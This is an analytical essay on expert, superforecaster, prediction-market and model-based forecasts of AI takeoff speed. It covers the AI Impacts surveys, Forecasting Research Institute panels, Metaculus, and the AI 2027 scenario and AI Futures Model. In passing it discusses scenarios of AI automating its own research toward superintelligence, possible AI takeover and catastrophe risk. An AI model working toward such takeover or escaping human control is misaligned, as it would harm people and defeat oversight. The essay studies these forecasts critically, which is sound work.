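In 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, began surveying people who had published at leading AI conferences, a better sample than earlier surveys had used. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, 352 of 1,634 researchers replied (22%), and they were a pretty good cross-section of the field because the survey "didn't oversample experts at weird futurist conferences". AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with 738 respondents and in 2023 with 2,778, a response rate of 15%. A fourth survey, conducted in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents.

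These surveys use a stricter definition of HLMI, which requires unaided machines to outperform people at every task. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each participant received one of three questions about an intelligence explosion:

- **The argument itself.** Respondents read that "if AI systems do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. In less than five years, the argument continues, this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. Respondents chose one of five bands for the chance that the argument is broadly correct.
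- **Faster technology.** How likely is it that global technological progress will increase dramatically within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30?
- **Better machines.** How likely is it that AI will be vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years of HLMI, and within 30?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, compares the median answers with those from the two earlier rounds. The number of respondents is in brackets.

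| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion argument broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Much faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Much faster technological progress within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than people within 2 years | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
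| AI vastly better than people within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

A median of "41–60%" sounds as though most researchers considered the argument a coin toss. The full spread of answers in 2016, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), looks quite different:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
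| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

The median does not show how widely the researchers disagreed. Only about a fifth chose the middle band, and the largest group chose the lowest. Half the respondents chose "about even" or higher and half chose something lower, so the median falls on the border between two bands. With 232 answers, chance could move that split by about six percentage points either way, so a slightly different sample could easily have produced a median of "unlikely".

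In the same survey, 65% of respondents said AI had progressed faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and only 11% said the reverse. Many evidently accepted something like Kurzweil's claim that progress accelerates, but not Good's feedback loop.

Respondents gave dramatic technological progress within two years a 20% chance, but vastly superhuman AI only 10%. One explanation for the gap is that AI no better than a good scientist could speed up technology a great deal if companies ran millions of copies. However, different people answered the two questions, and the gap may come from the wording.

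### Whether opinion moved

Only one of the five medians changed between 2016 and 2023, rising from 50% to 60%. Over the same period researchers moved their dates for HLMI earlier, with nearly all of the shift coming between 2022 and 2023. In the combined forecasts, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by about 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

Researchers may have concluded that human-level AI was closer without changing their minds about what would follow. Alternatively, 10%, 20% and 80% may be stock answers that people give when they mean "unlikely" or "likely" and haven't worked anything out. The surveys don't show whether respondents had a settled view. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cautiously concludes that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but "did give substantial credence to it". That seems right,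 and it is very different from the "overall skepticism" of the 2009 panel.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the December 2024 survey, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Sooner" refers to when advanced AI arrives, not how fast it improves afterwards.

### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts asks two questions about human-level AI: when machines will outperform people at every task, and when every occupation could be fully automated. The answers should be close together, because jobs consist of tasks and a machine that does every task better should be able to do every job.

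| Survey | Every task, 50% chance by | Every occupation, 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The difference probably comes from the wording of the questions. "Task" may make researchers think of something like a benchmark, while "occupation" may make them think of a nurse or a judge. Slow adoption can't explain the difference, because the second question asks when automation becomes possible, not when employers adopt it. It is also unlikely that more cautious people happened to get the question about occupations, since AI Impacts assigns questions at random.

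Headlines usually quote the earlier date. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (AI Impacts, 2022) gave a preliminary date of 2059 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and acknowledged that leaving out the occupations question biased the figure.

Even the earlier date depends on choices analysts make after the survey closes. Each respondent gives only three points, such as the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's points and combine the curves into one forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps require judgement calls. The year 2047 comes from this procedure, and hardly any respondents may have given that year themselves.

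The two dates in the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, more than twice the longest takeoff in the questionnaire. If changing a noun in the question can move a forecast that far, a ten-point difference between two takeoff questions means very little.

### Why a date for human-level AI doesn't give a takeoff speed

The arrival date of human-level AI is a separate question from how quickly superintelligence will follow, though news reports often treat an early date as a prediction of a singularity. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2030, followed by forty years of gradual improvement, doesn't believe in a fast takeoff, while someone who expects it in 2060, with superintelligence six months later, does.

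AI Impacts' definition of HLMI causes a further problem, because the two-year period starts only when machines are better than people at everything. To set off an explosion, AI would have to be good at AI research, which could happen long before it outperformed people at plumbing or nursing. A respondent who expected the explosion to come before HLMI would have no obvious way to answer a question about whether progress would speed up *after* it. Müller and Bostrom started the period earlier, at typical human performance in most professions, so their respondents were judging a larger advance.

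The surveys used only two time frames, 2 and 30 years, so they also give only a rough picture of takeoff speed. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, so the median respondent, who gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years, could have given a fast takeoff at most 10%. The surveys can't distinguish a three-year takeoff, which would overturn most people's plans, from one that takes a generation, because both fall between 2 and 30 years.

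### Who answers and how well they can guess

Because 85% of the people invited didn't reply, those who did may not be representative. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the method, describes several precautions. In 2023 the team wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, offered to pay them, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI would have no special reason to take part. Of those who answered any questions, 95% finished the survey.

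The team also compared respondents with people who hadn't replied. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did expected HLMI sooner. These biases are modest and don't all skew the results in the same direction.

Grace's best evidence that the survey did not disproportionately attract worried researchers is that only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median probability of human extinction or something similar, 5%, as the whole group. This makes skewed participation less of a concern for the extinction figure, but people who agree about extinction can still disagree about the speed of takeoff.

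A larger sample wouldn't remove the bias caused by some researchers declining to respond. A University College London team surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers, more than AI Impacts ever has, but AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%. Repeating a survey is more useful. If the same sorts of people decline each time, their absence distorts every round in roughly the same way, so changes between rounds are still informative. However, AI Impacts expanded its list from two publication venues to six in 2023, which slightly weakens the comparison with 2022.

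Respondents' skill at forecasting is a bigger worry than their selection. Learning to train neural networks doesn't teach people to estimate the probability of events decades away, and the survey takes only about 15 minutes. The median respondent in December 2024 expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open mathematics problem. Todd counts this forecast among the clearest misses in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Grace herself sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Smaller panels, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), include people with a proven record of accurate forecasts.

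The guesses still indicate how seriously AI researchers take the idea of an intelligence explosion. If nearly all of them had regarded it as fantasy, most answers would have fallen in the lowest band. In 2016, six years before ChatGPT, about three-quarters of respondents chose a higher band, and very few of them can have had a commercial reason to promote the idea.

More recent surveys have tended to ask about other things. The London team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* states that the value of the answers did not lie in "their predictive power". In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced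 AI. A researcher could favour this because of job losses or cyberattacks, or because even a 5% chance of an intelligence explosion seems too high.

Even the December 2024 survey predates most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. Its respondents answered two months before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they were judging a feedback loop that nobody had yet seen start. A researcher answering the same questions today could consider METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic and might reasonably answer differently.

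## Panels of experts and superforecasters

Organisers of forecasting panels try to improve on surveys of researchers, who rarely learn how accurate their answers about the distant future were and face no penalty for careless ones. They recruit people with a record of accurate predictions alongside specialists, write questions that can later be settled, and reward accuracy. In the study that bears most directly on a fast takeoff, the median AI expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%.

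### How panels work

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who finished in the top 2% in any year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on the website Good Judgment Open. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly by forecasting geopolitics, so their skill may not carry over to AI.

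Panelists give probabilities or ranges and explain their reasons in writing. The organisers decide in advance how they will judge the outcome, and pay more for accurate forecasts. A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has a 20% chance. Saying so gives an expected penalty of:

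0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.16

Stating 5% raises the expected penalty to about 0.18, and stating 50% raises it to 0.25. The forecaster therefore does best by stating their true belief. People giving interviews or writing company blog posts don't always have that incentive.

However, nobody can score a forecast for 2040 until 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the two panel studies described here, therefore asks about both near and distant events. It plans to check whether the people who forecast the near events well hold different views about the long run from the other participants.

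### A threefold acceleration before 2029

In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR and the institute asked eight AI experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. At that pace, each year would bring as much improvement as the previous three years had, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

Specifically, participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, or a millionfold in total, tripling the pace would mean growing a millionfold in two years, or a thousandfold a year.

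Growth between two AI models is difficult to measure. METR defined it as the extra computing power a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. No single benchmark covers models that far apart, so the definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge when two models have equal economic value.

Both groups thought the supply of computing power was unlikely to start growing much faster. They expected the fastest gains to come from post-training, the further training a model receives after its main training run. If computing power keeps growing at its old pace, the first step of Cotra's calculation implies that algorithms would have to improve four to five times as fast as before. That speedup would be hard to achieve, though achieving it once would not amount to an explosion.

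| Question | Experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

METR concluded that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. However, nearly all the change in estimates came from the superforecasters. If the experts considered such a result important and were not already almost sure of it, their estimate should have risen well above 20%. Perhaps they did expect it, or the pattern may be an accident of a tiny sample. The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and the fifth, so one person can shift it.

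Both groups agreed that they would learn little if AI outperformed people on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research tasks, because many already expected this by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

### Fast AI in a slow world

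The groups disagreed most about what would happen outside the laboratory. The extreme events included world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, but the superforecasters' estimates started so low that they hardly changed in absolute terms.

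The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters were split on the first point and doubted the second, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene. Someone can therefore expect AI research to speed up dramatically without expecting a singularity in the wider world.

METR warned that some of the medians are fragile because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts were also not typical AI researchers. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a relevant master's degree, and three others had done machine-learning research. METR invited people for their experience in research or in forecasting AI, and the forecasters are probably more likely than most researchers to have thought hard about takeoff.

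### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's larger project began in June 2025 and is due to run monthly for at least three years. Its 339 experts included 119 people from policy organisations, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. Murphy and colleagues recruited the kinds of expert policymakers consult, such as highly cited scientists and technical staff at AI companies. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, compared with about 15 minutes for the AI Impacts questionnaire.

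Returning to the same people helps explain why forecasts change, which is hard to tell from the older surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether AI Impacts' date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047 because researchers learned something from recent progress or because they were following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. A panel with stable membership can show which individuals changed their minds, and later whether they were right to.

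Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups of experts, and few were statistically significant. This is some evidence that people in industry are not simply talking up their products, but only 20 of the 76 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The experts also disagreed a lot, which the panel's medians don't show. Across the questions that let people express uncertainty, about half the variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

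### Three pictures of 2030

In the first wave, panelists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. An AI system counted as able to do a task if it could do it about as reliably as a professional and at no greater cost, even if nobody used it for that task.

| Area | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | AI reviews the literature well, but people make nearly all the breakthroughs | Automated laboratories with human assistants make quick, incremental advances | AI researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months |
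| Freelance programming | About half of eight-hour jobs | Nearly all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher could release after ordinary editing | Novels good enough for a major prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some modern homes | Do it as well as most people in any American home | Do the dishes in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

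The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, leaving 49% for moderate. The median for rapid was 20%, and the middle half of the experts gave between 10% and 30%. One expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged". Another thought it essentially described AGI, and expected AGI by about 2030. Others argued that major systems take longer than four or five years to change, or that METR's time-horizon trend pointed to the moderate scenario.

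Even a clear probability of the rapid scenario would be an imperfect guide to takeoff. The scenario, like AI Impacts' definition of human-level AI, includes abilities that an explosion wouldn't need, such as plumbing, so a panelist might reasonably choose "moderate" even if an explosion were already under way in software. AI might also reach the rapid scenario through steady progress, without an explosion.

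### Is 23% a probability?

Murphy and colleagues' first version, released on 10 November 2025, gave the 23% as the average expert's estimate of the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. Panelists had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in a follow-up survey in December 2030.

The two numbers can differ considerably. Take a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 17% chance. This person expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is:

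0.17 × 85% + 0.83 × 10% ≈ 23%

Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would give the same answer. So would someone who gave rapid progress a 30% chance and expected three-quarters of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happened and nobody to if it didn't.

Critics pointed this out on an online forum, and the institute corrected its text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. The institute's researchers defended the question's design, saying that opinions may still differ in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that asking for a share of votes let them score the answers and reward accuracy. They also noted that the paper's main findings rest on several questions.

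The defence explains why the institute asked for vote shares, but it doesn't show what probabilities the panelists themselves would have given. At least one panelist also admitted to misreading the task. The critics suggested also asking each person directly for the probability of each scenario, which would have taken the panelists little time.

Another complaint was that even the slow scenario included a lot of progress, which left panelists nothing slower to choose. The institute replied that people were picking the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Some of the spread in panelists' answers may therefore reflect disagreement about what AI could already do in 2025.

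Another question in the first wave avoided the problem with vote shares by asking panelists how likely AI was to reach different levels of impact by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is an event that changes the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans. Experts gave a 32% chance of level 9 or above and the public 22%, with superforecasters in between. The institute considers the scale too subjective to settle which level AI has reached, so nobody can score these answers.

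### Looking for signs of an explosion

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the organisers designed the questions in the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, to draw out forecasts about AI setting off an explosion by improving AI. But the published highlights are mostly about things an explosion might affect.

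Panelists estimated when at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert said 2032, the median superforecaster 2033 and the median member of the public 2031. All three groups gave a 5% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. The median expert also expected the value of leading AI companies to rise from $14.2 million per employee to $20 million by the end of 2030. Experts predicted that the capacity of the world's largest data centres would grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by 2030, while superforecasters predicted 86 and the public 83.

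Most of these people evidently expected strong but not runaway growth. However, the questions test the mechanism only loosely, because investors' moods affect company values and a software-only singularity wouldn't need additional data centres.

A more direct question asked experts to predict AI scores on a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Forecasters who underestimate AI's programming ability may also underestimate how soon AI can speed up research, though they can't determine from a benchmark score alone how much faster the research would go.

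### What changed by spring 2026

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute headlined its summary with a change in timelines, but the question it repeated from the first wave was about impact. 264 experts and superforecasters answered that question both times.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected level of impact by 2040, asked in mid-2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
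| The same, asked in spring 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Year by which AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, and their average nearly caught up. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks sooner than experts did. This reverses the pattern of 2025, when experts tended to predict faster progress wherever the two groups differed, and it makes the pilot's 8% look out of date. However, about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than one level.

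Level 10 on the impact scale, an event like the rise of humans, comes closest to a singularity. In spring 2026, experts on average gave it an 11% chance by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Such an event could still unfold over decades, so these forecasts are more about the size of the change than its speed.

The institute also asked about AGI. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

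These answers suggest that many experts thought rapid progress by 2030 was less likely than the disputed 23%. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The rapid scenario includes most of what this definition of AGI requires, adds highly capable robots, and has to arrive nine years sooner. Experts who really gave it a 23% chance by 2030 should have given AGI a higher chance by 2039, especially after raising their expectations of AI's impact. The comparison isn't exact, because it mixes averages with medians and the AGI definition covers every office job.

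### What they expect if progress is rapid

The next survey, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts' median probability that AI causes one depends heavily on which scenario they assume for 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
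|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before a larger one could happen.

Superforecasters thought a smaller disaster more likely than experts did. Their median chance of AI causing an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The very low figures that superforecasters gave in the pilot therefore reflect doubt that harm would spread as far or as fast as the pilot's experts feared, rather than a belief that AI is harmless.

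Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction might not interrupt a takeoff, because a company barred from releasing a model could still use it internally to build the next one, unless the government restricted that too.

Panelists also expected rapid progress to bring large benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, they predicted that life expectancy would rise by ten years and that diseases medicine cannot currently eradicate would cause over a million fewer deaths. These changes would be enormous, but people could still recognise the resulting world.

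### From AGI to superintelligence on public websites

The pseudonymous user casens (2021) posted *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts. The question concerns the length of takeoff, measured from the first "weak" AGI to the first superintelligent AI. A "weak" AGI has to meet a lower standard than the one in the site's separate question about general AI.

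| Date of reading | Median gap | Middle half of the forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 months | 12.1 to 141.6 months | 283 |
| July 2025 | 29.9 months | 8.2 to 120 months | 320 |
| October 2025 | 32.8 months | 9.5 to 135 months | 332 |
| July to October 2026 | 28.1 months | 8.5 to 117 months | 357 |

The most recent figures from Metaculus imply a one-in-four chance that superintelligence follows within about eight and a half months, which would be a fast takeoff, and a one-in-four chance that it takes nearly ten years or more. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 12.1% chance of a gap longer than 50 years.

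The Metaculus forecasters' median estimate of the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence was 28 months, so they gave a little under even odds to a gap of two years or less. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave only 10%, even though they were judging progress from a higher starting point, AI that beats people at every task. Starting from weak AGI should make the gap longer, so the different starting points can't explain why the Metaculus forecasters expected a shorter one. They may have had a lower standard for superintelligence, or more recent evidence. Metaculus probably also attracts people who already expect fast progress.

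The median fell by a third between November 2024 and the latest reading, but 74 more people had joined by then. Unlike the figures from the institute's panel, these don't show whether the median fell because people changed their minds or because newcomers held different views.

Barnett (2020), in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked a similar question about a "superintelligent oracle". On 30 October 2025, the median across 240 forecasters was 22.4 months, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 5 to 159 months. The wording changed the median somewhat, but the uncertainty was huge in both cases.

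The site's forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. In the latest reading, the median date for weak AGI was 3 September 2027. Adding the forecast gap of 28 months gives superintelligence around January 2030, ten months before the median date for full AGI, the more demanding kind, which was 8 November 2030. Medians do not add up exactly, and the long tail of slow outcomes would push the combined date later. Even so, the forecasts leave little or no time between full AGI and superintelligence. Many more people answered the AGI questions than the one about the gap, and few may have compared the answers.

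Metaculus has scheduled the gap question to resolve in 2200, so forecasters are unlikely to learn their score on it. That leaves the incentive that makes panels attractive very weak for this question.

Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* uses a stricter definition. Superintelligence has to arrive within six months of the first AGI and cause major social, political or environmental change within those same six months. In February 2026, the market's roughly 20 traders, betting play money, put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 20%. Prices in such a small market are weak evidence. They still implied a 1.3% chance of a fast takeoff before 2025, more than a year after that deadline had passed, and a slightly lower chance of one before 2026, even though any takeoff before 2025 would also be before 2026.

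### Forecasts made before November 2026

All these forecasts predate METR's assessment of 5 November 2026, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. The pilot predates it by more than a year, and the panel's eighth wave closed six months before it.

The assessment matters most for the pilot's question, because the last two-year period that could count begins in January 2027. A pace that rose steadily from 2x at the start of 2027 to 4x at the end of 2028 would average the required 3x. A slower pace would be enough if progress in 2024 and 2025, METR's baseline for Anthropic, was already faster than in 2018 to 2023, the pilot's baseline. However, one company's benchmark scores are not the same as effective compute for the best models overall.

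The pilot's superforecasters gave a median of 8%, which rose to 18% when they assumed that AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. METR did not find that at Anthropic, where AI was still mostly helping people. A superforecaster who still held the pilot's views would have good reason to go above 8%, but not yet to 18%.

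## Scenarios and model-based forecasts

A panel's median gives a date or a probability, but not how the event would happen. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, describes that process, first in a written story and then in a computer model. In November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the group's forecasters all thought that AI that could take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027. Other prominent forecasters gave lower odds, and one doesn't expect full automation until around 2040.

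### How a scenario differs from a probability forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence. In one ending the AI companies keep racing, and in the other they slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The five authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

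Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, explained its purpose on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He said that plenty of people thought AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through what that would look like.

Unlike a probability forecast, which covers many outcomes, a scenario follows one in detail. That detail makes it easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole. If a scenario has ten steps, each 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%.

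The title is also easy to misread, which the authors tried to correct with a note in November 2025. They had considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029, and spread the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year would be 2027, but the median would be 2029, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 would be only 25%.

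Choosing the most likely next event at every step also tends to produce a scenario in which AI progresses quickly. A failed training run or a chip shortage may be unlikely in any given month, so the writers leave it out, even though some such setback will probably happen over two years.

### The steps from coding to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) gave the numbers behind the story's last nine months. They assumed that a superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027 and that training compute would stop growing, then estimated how long each later step would take.

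| Milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone (80% interval) | Date in the "race" ending | Median forecast (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder on AI research, but faster and cheaply | 5x | 4 years (1.5 to 10), plus a 15% chance of no gap | March 2027 | March 2027, by assumption |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | 25x | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
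| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | 250x | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Superintelligence: much better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000x | | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

For the first speed-up, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast. People would still have to choose the experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. The 25x figure came mainly from surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

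The forecast converts human years into calendar time by dividing them by a speed-up that rises along the way. People alone would need 19 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one. That would take about nine months at a constant 25x speed-up and about four weeks at a constant 250x. Because the speed-up climbs from 25x to 250x over the period, the forecast allows about four months.

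The takeoff therefore depends on the speed-up rising at least as fast as the difficulty. If the speed-up had stayed at 25x, the 114 years of human work that come after the superhuman researcher would have taken about four and a half years instead of nine months.

Nobody has measured any of these later quantities. By giving an interval from 2.4 years to a million years, the forecasters are in effect admitting that they don't know, which is why their interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to the next century. Even for the first step, four forecasters from FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuition, which they considered unavoidable with so little evidence.

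### The AI Futures Model

At the end of 2025 the group replaced these calculations with the AI Futures Model. It simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about computing power, staff and what AI can do. In each one, AI takes over more of the coding and gradually acquires *research taste*, the judgement to choose good experiments and learn from the results. Better software then speeds up the next round of research.

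The forecasters follow three main milestones before superintelligence:

- **Automated Coder.** A leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR).** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

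*AI 2027* also required a SAR to work 30 times as fast as the best human researcher and to exist in 30 times as many copies as the company had researchers. The newer definition depends on which team a company would choose, so dates forecast under the two definitions are not strictly comparable.

The model first estimated how far today's AI was from an Automated Coder by extending the trend in METR's time horizons until AI could complete tasks of a chosen length. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the method serviceable but admitted it had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length of task AI must complete before a company could do without its engineers, and perhaps no finite length would be enough.

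In August 2026 the forecasters added two alternatives. One uses coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The other uses revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easy to observe, but they had to guess how much a company would earn by the time it automated its coding.

They gave most weight to coding uplift. In its simple version, the part of the uplift above 1x doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and 20x for an Automated Coder:

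(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19, or about 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on each.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Date of an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift in August 2026 was 1.04x, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Uplift was already 4x, the average in an April survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
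| Doubling time is 3.5 months, as the staff surveys imply after an adjustment | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs 32x, the full model's median | September 2028 |

The present uplift matters most, and a company could measure it today. The full model usually gives earlier dates than this sum because it accounts for AI speeding up the research that improves AI.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him similar dates, and this made him slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

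### How the dates moved before November

The forecasters adjust the model's output by judgement, so their personal medians differ from it and from each other.

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

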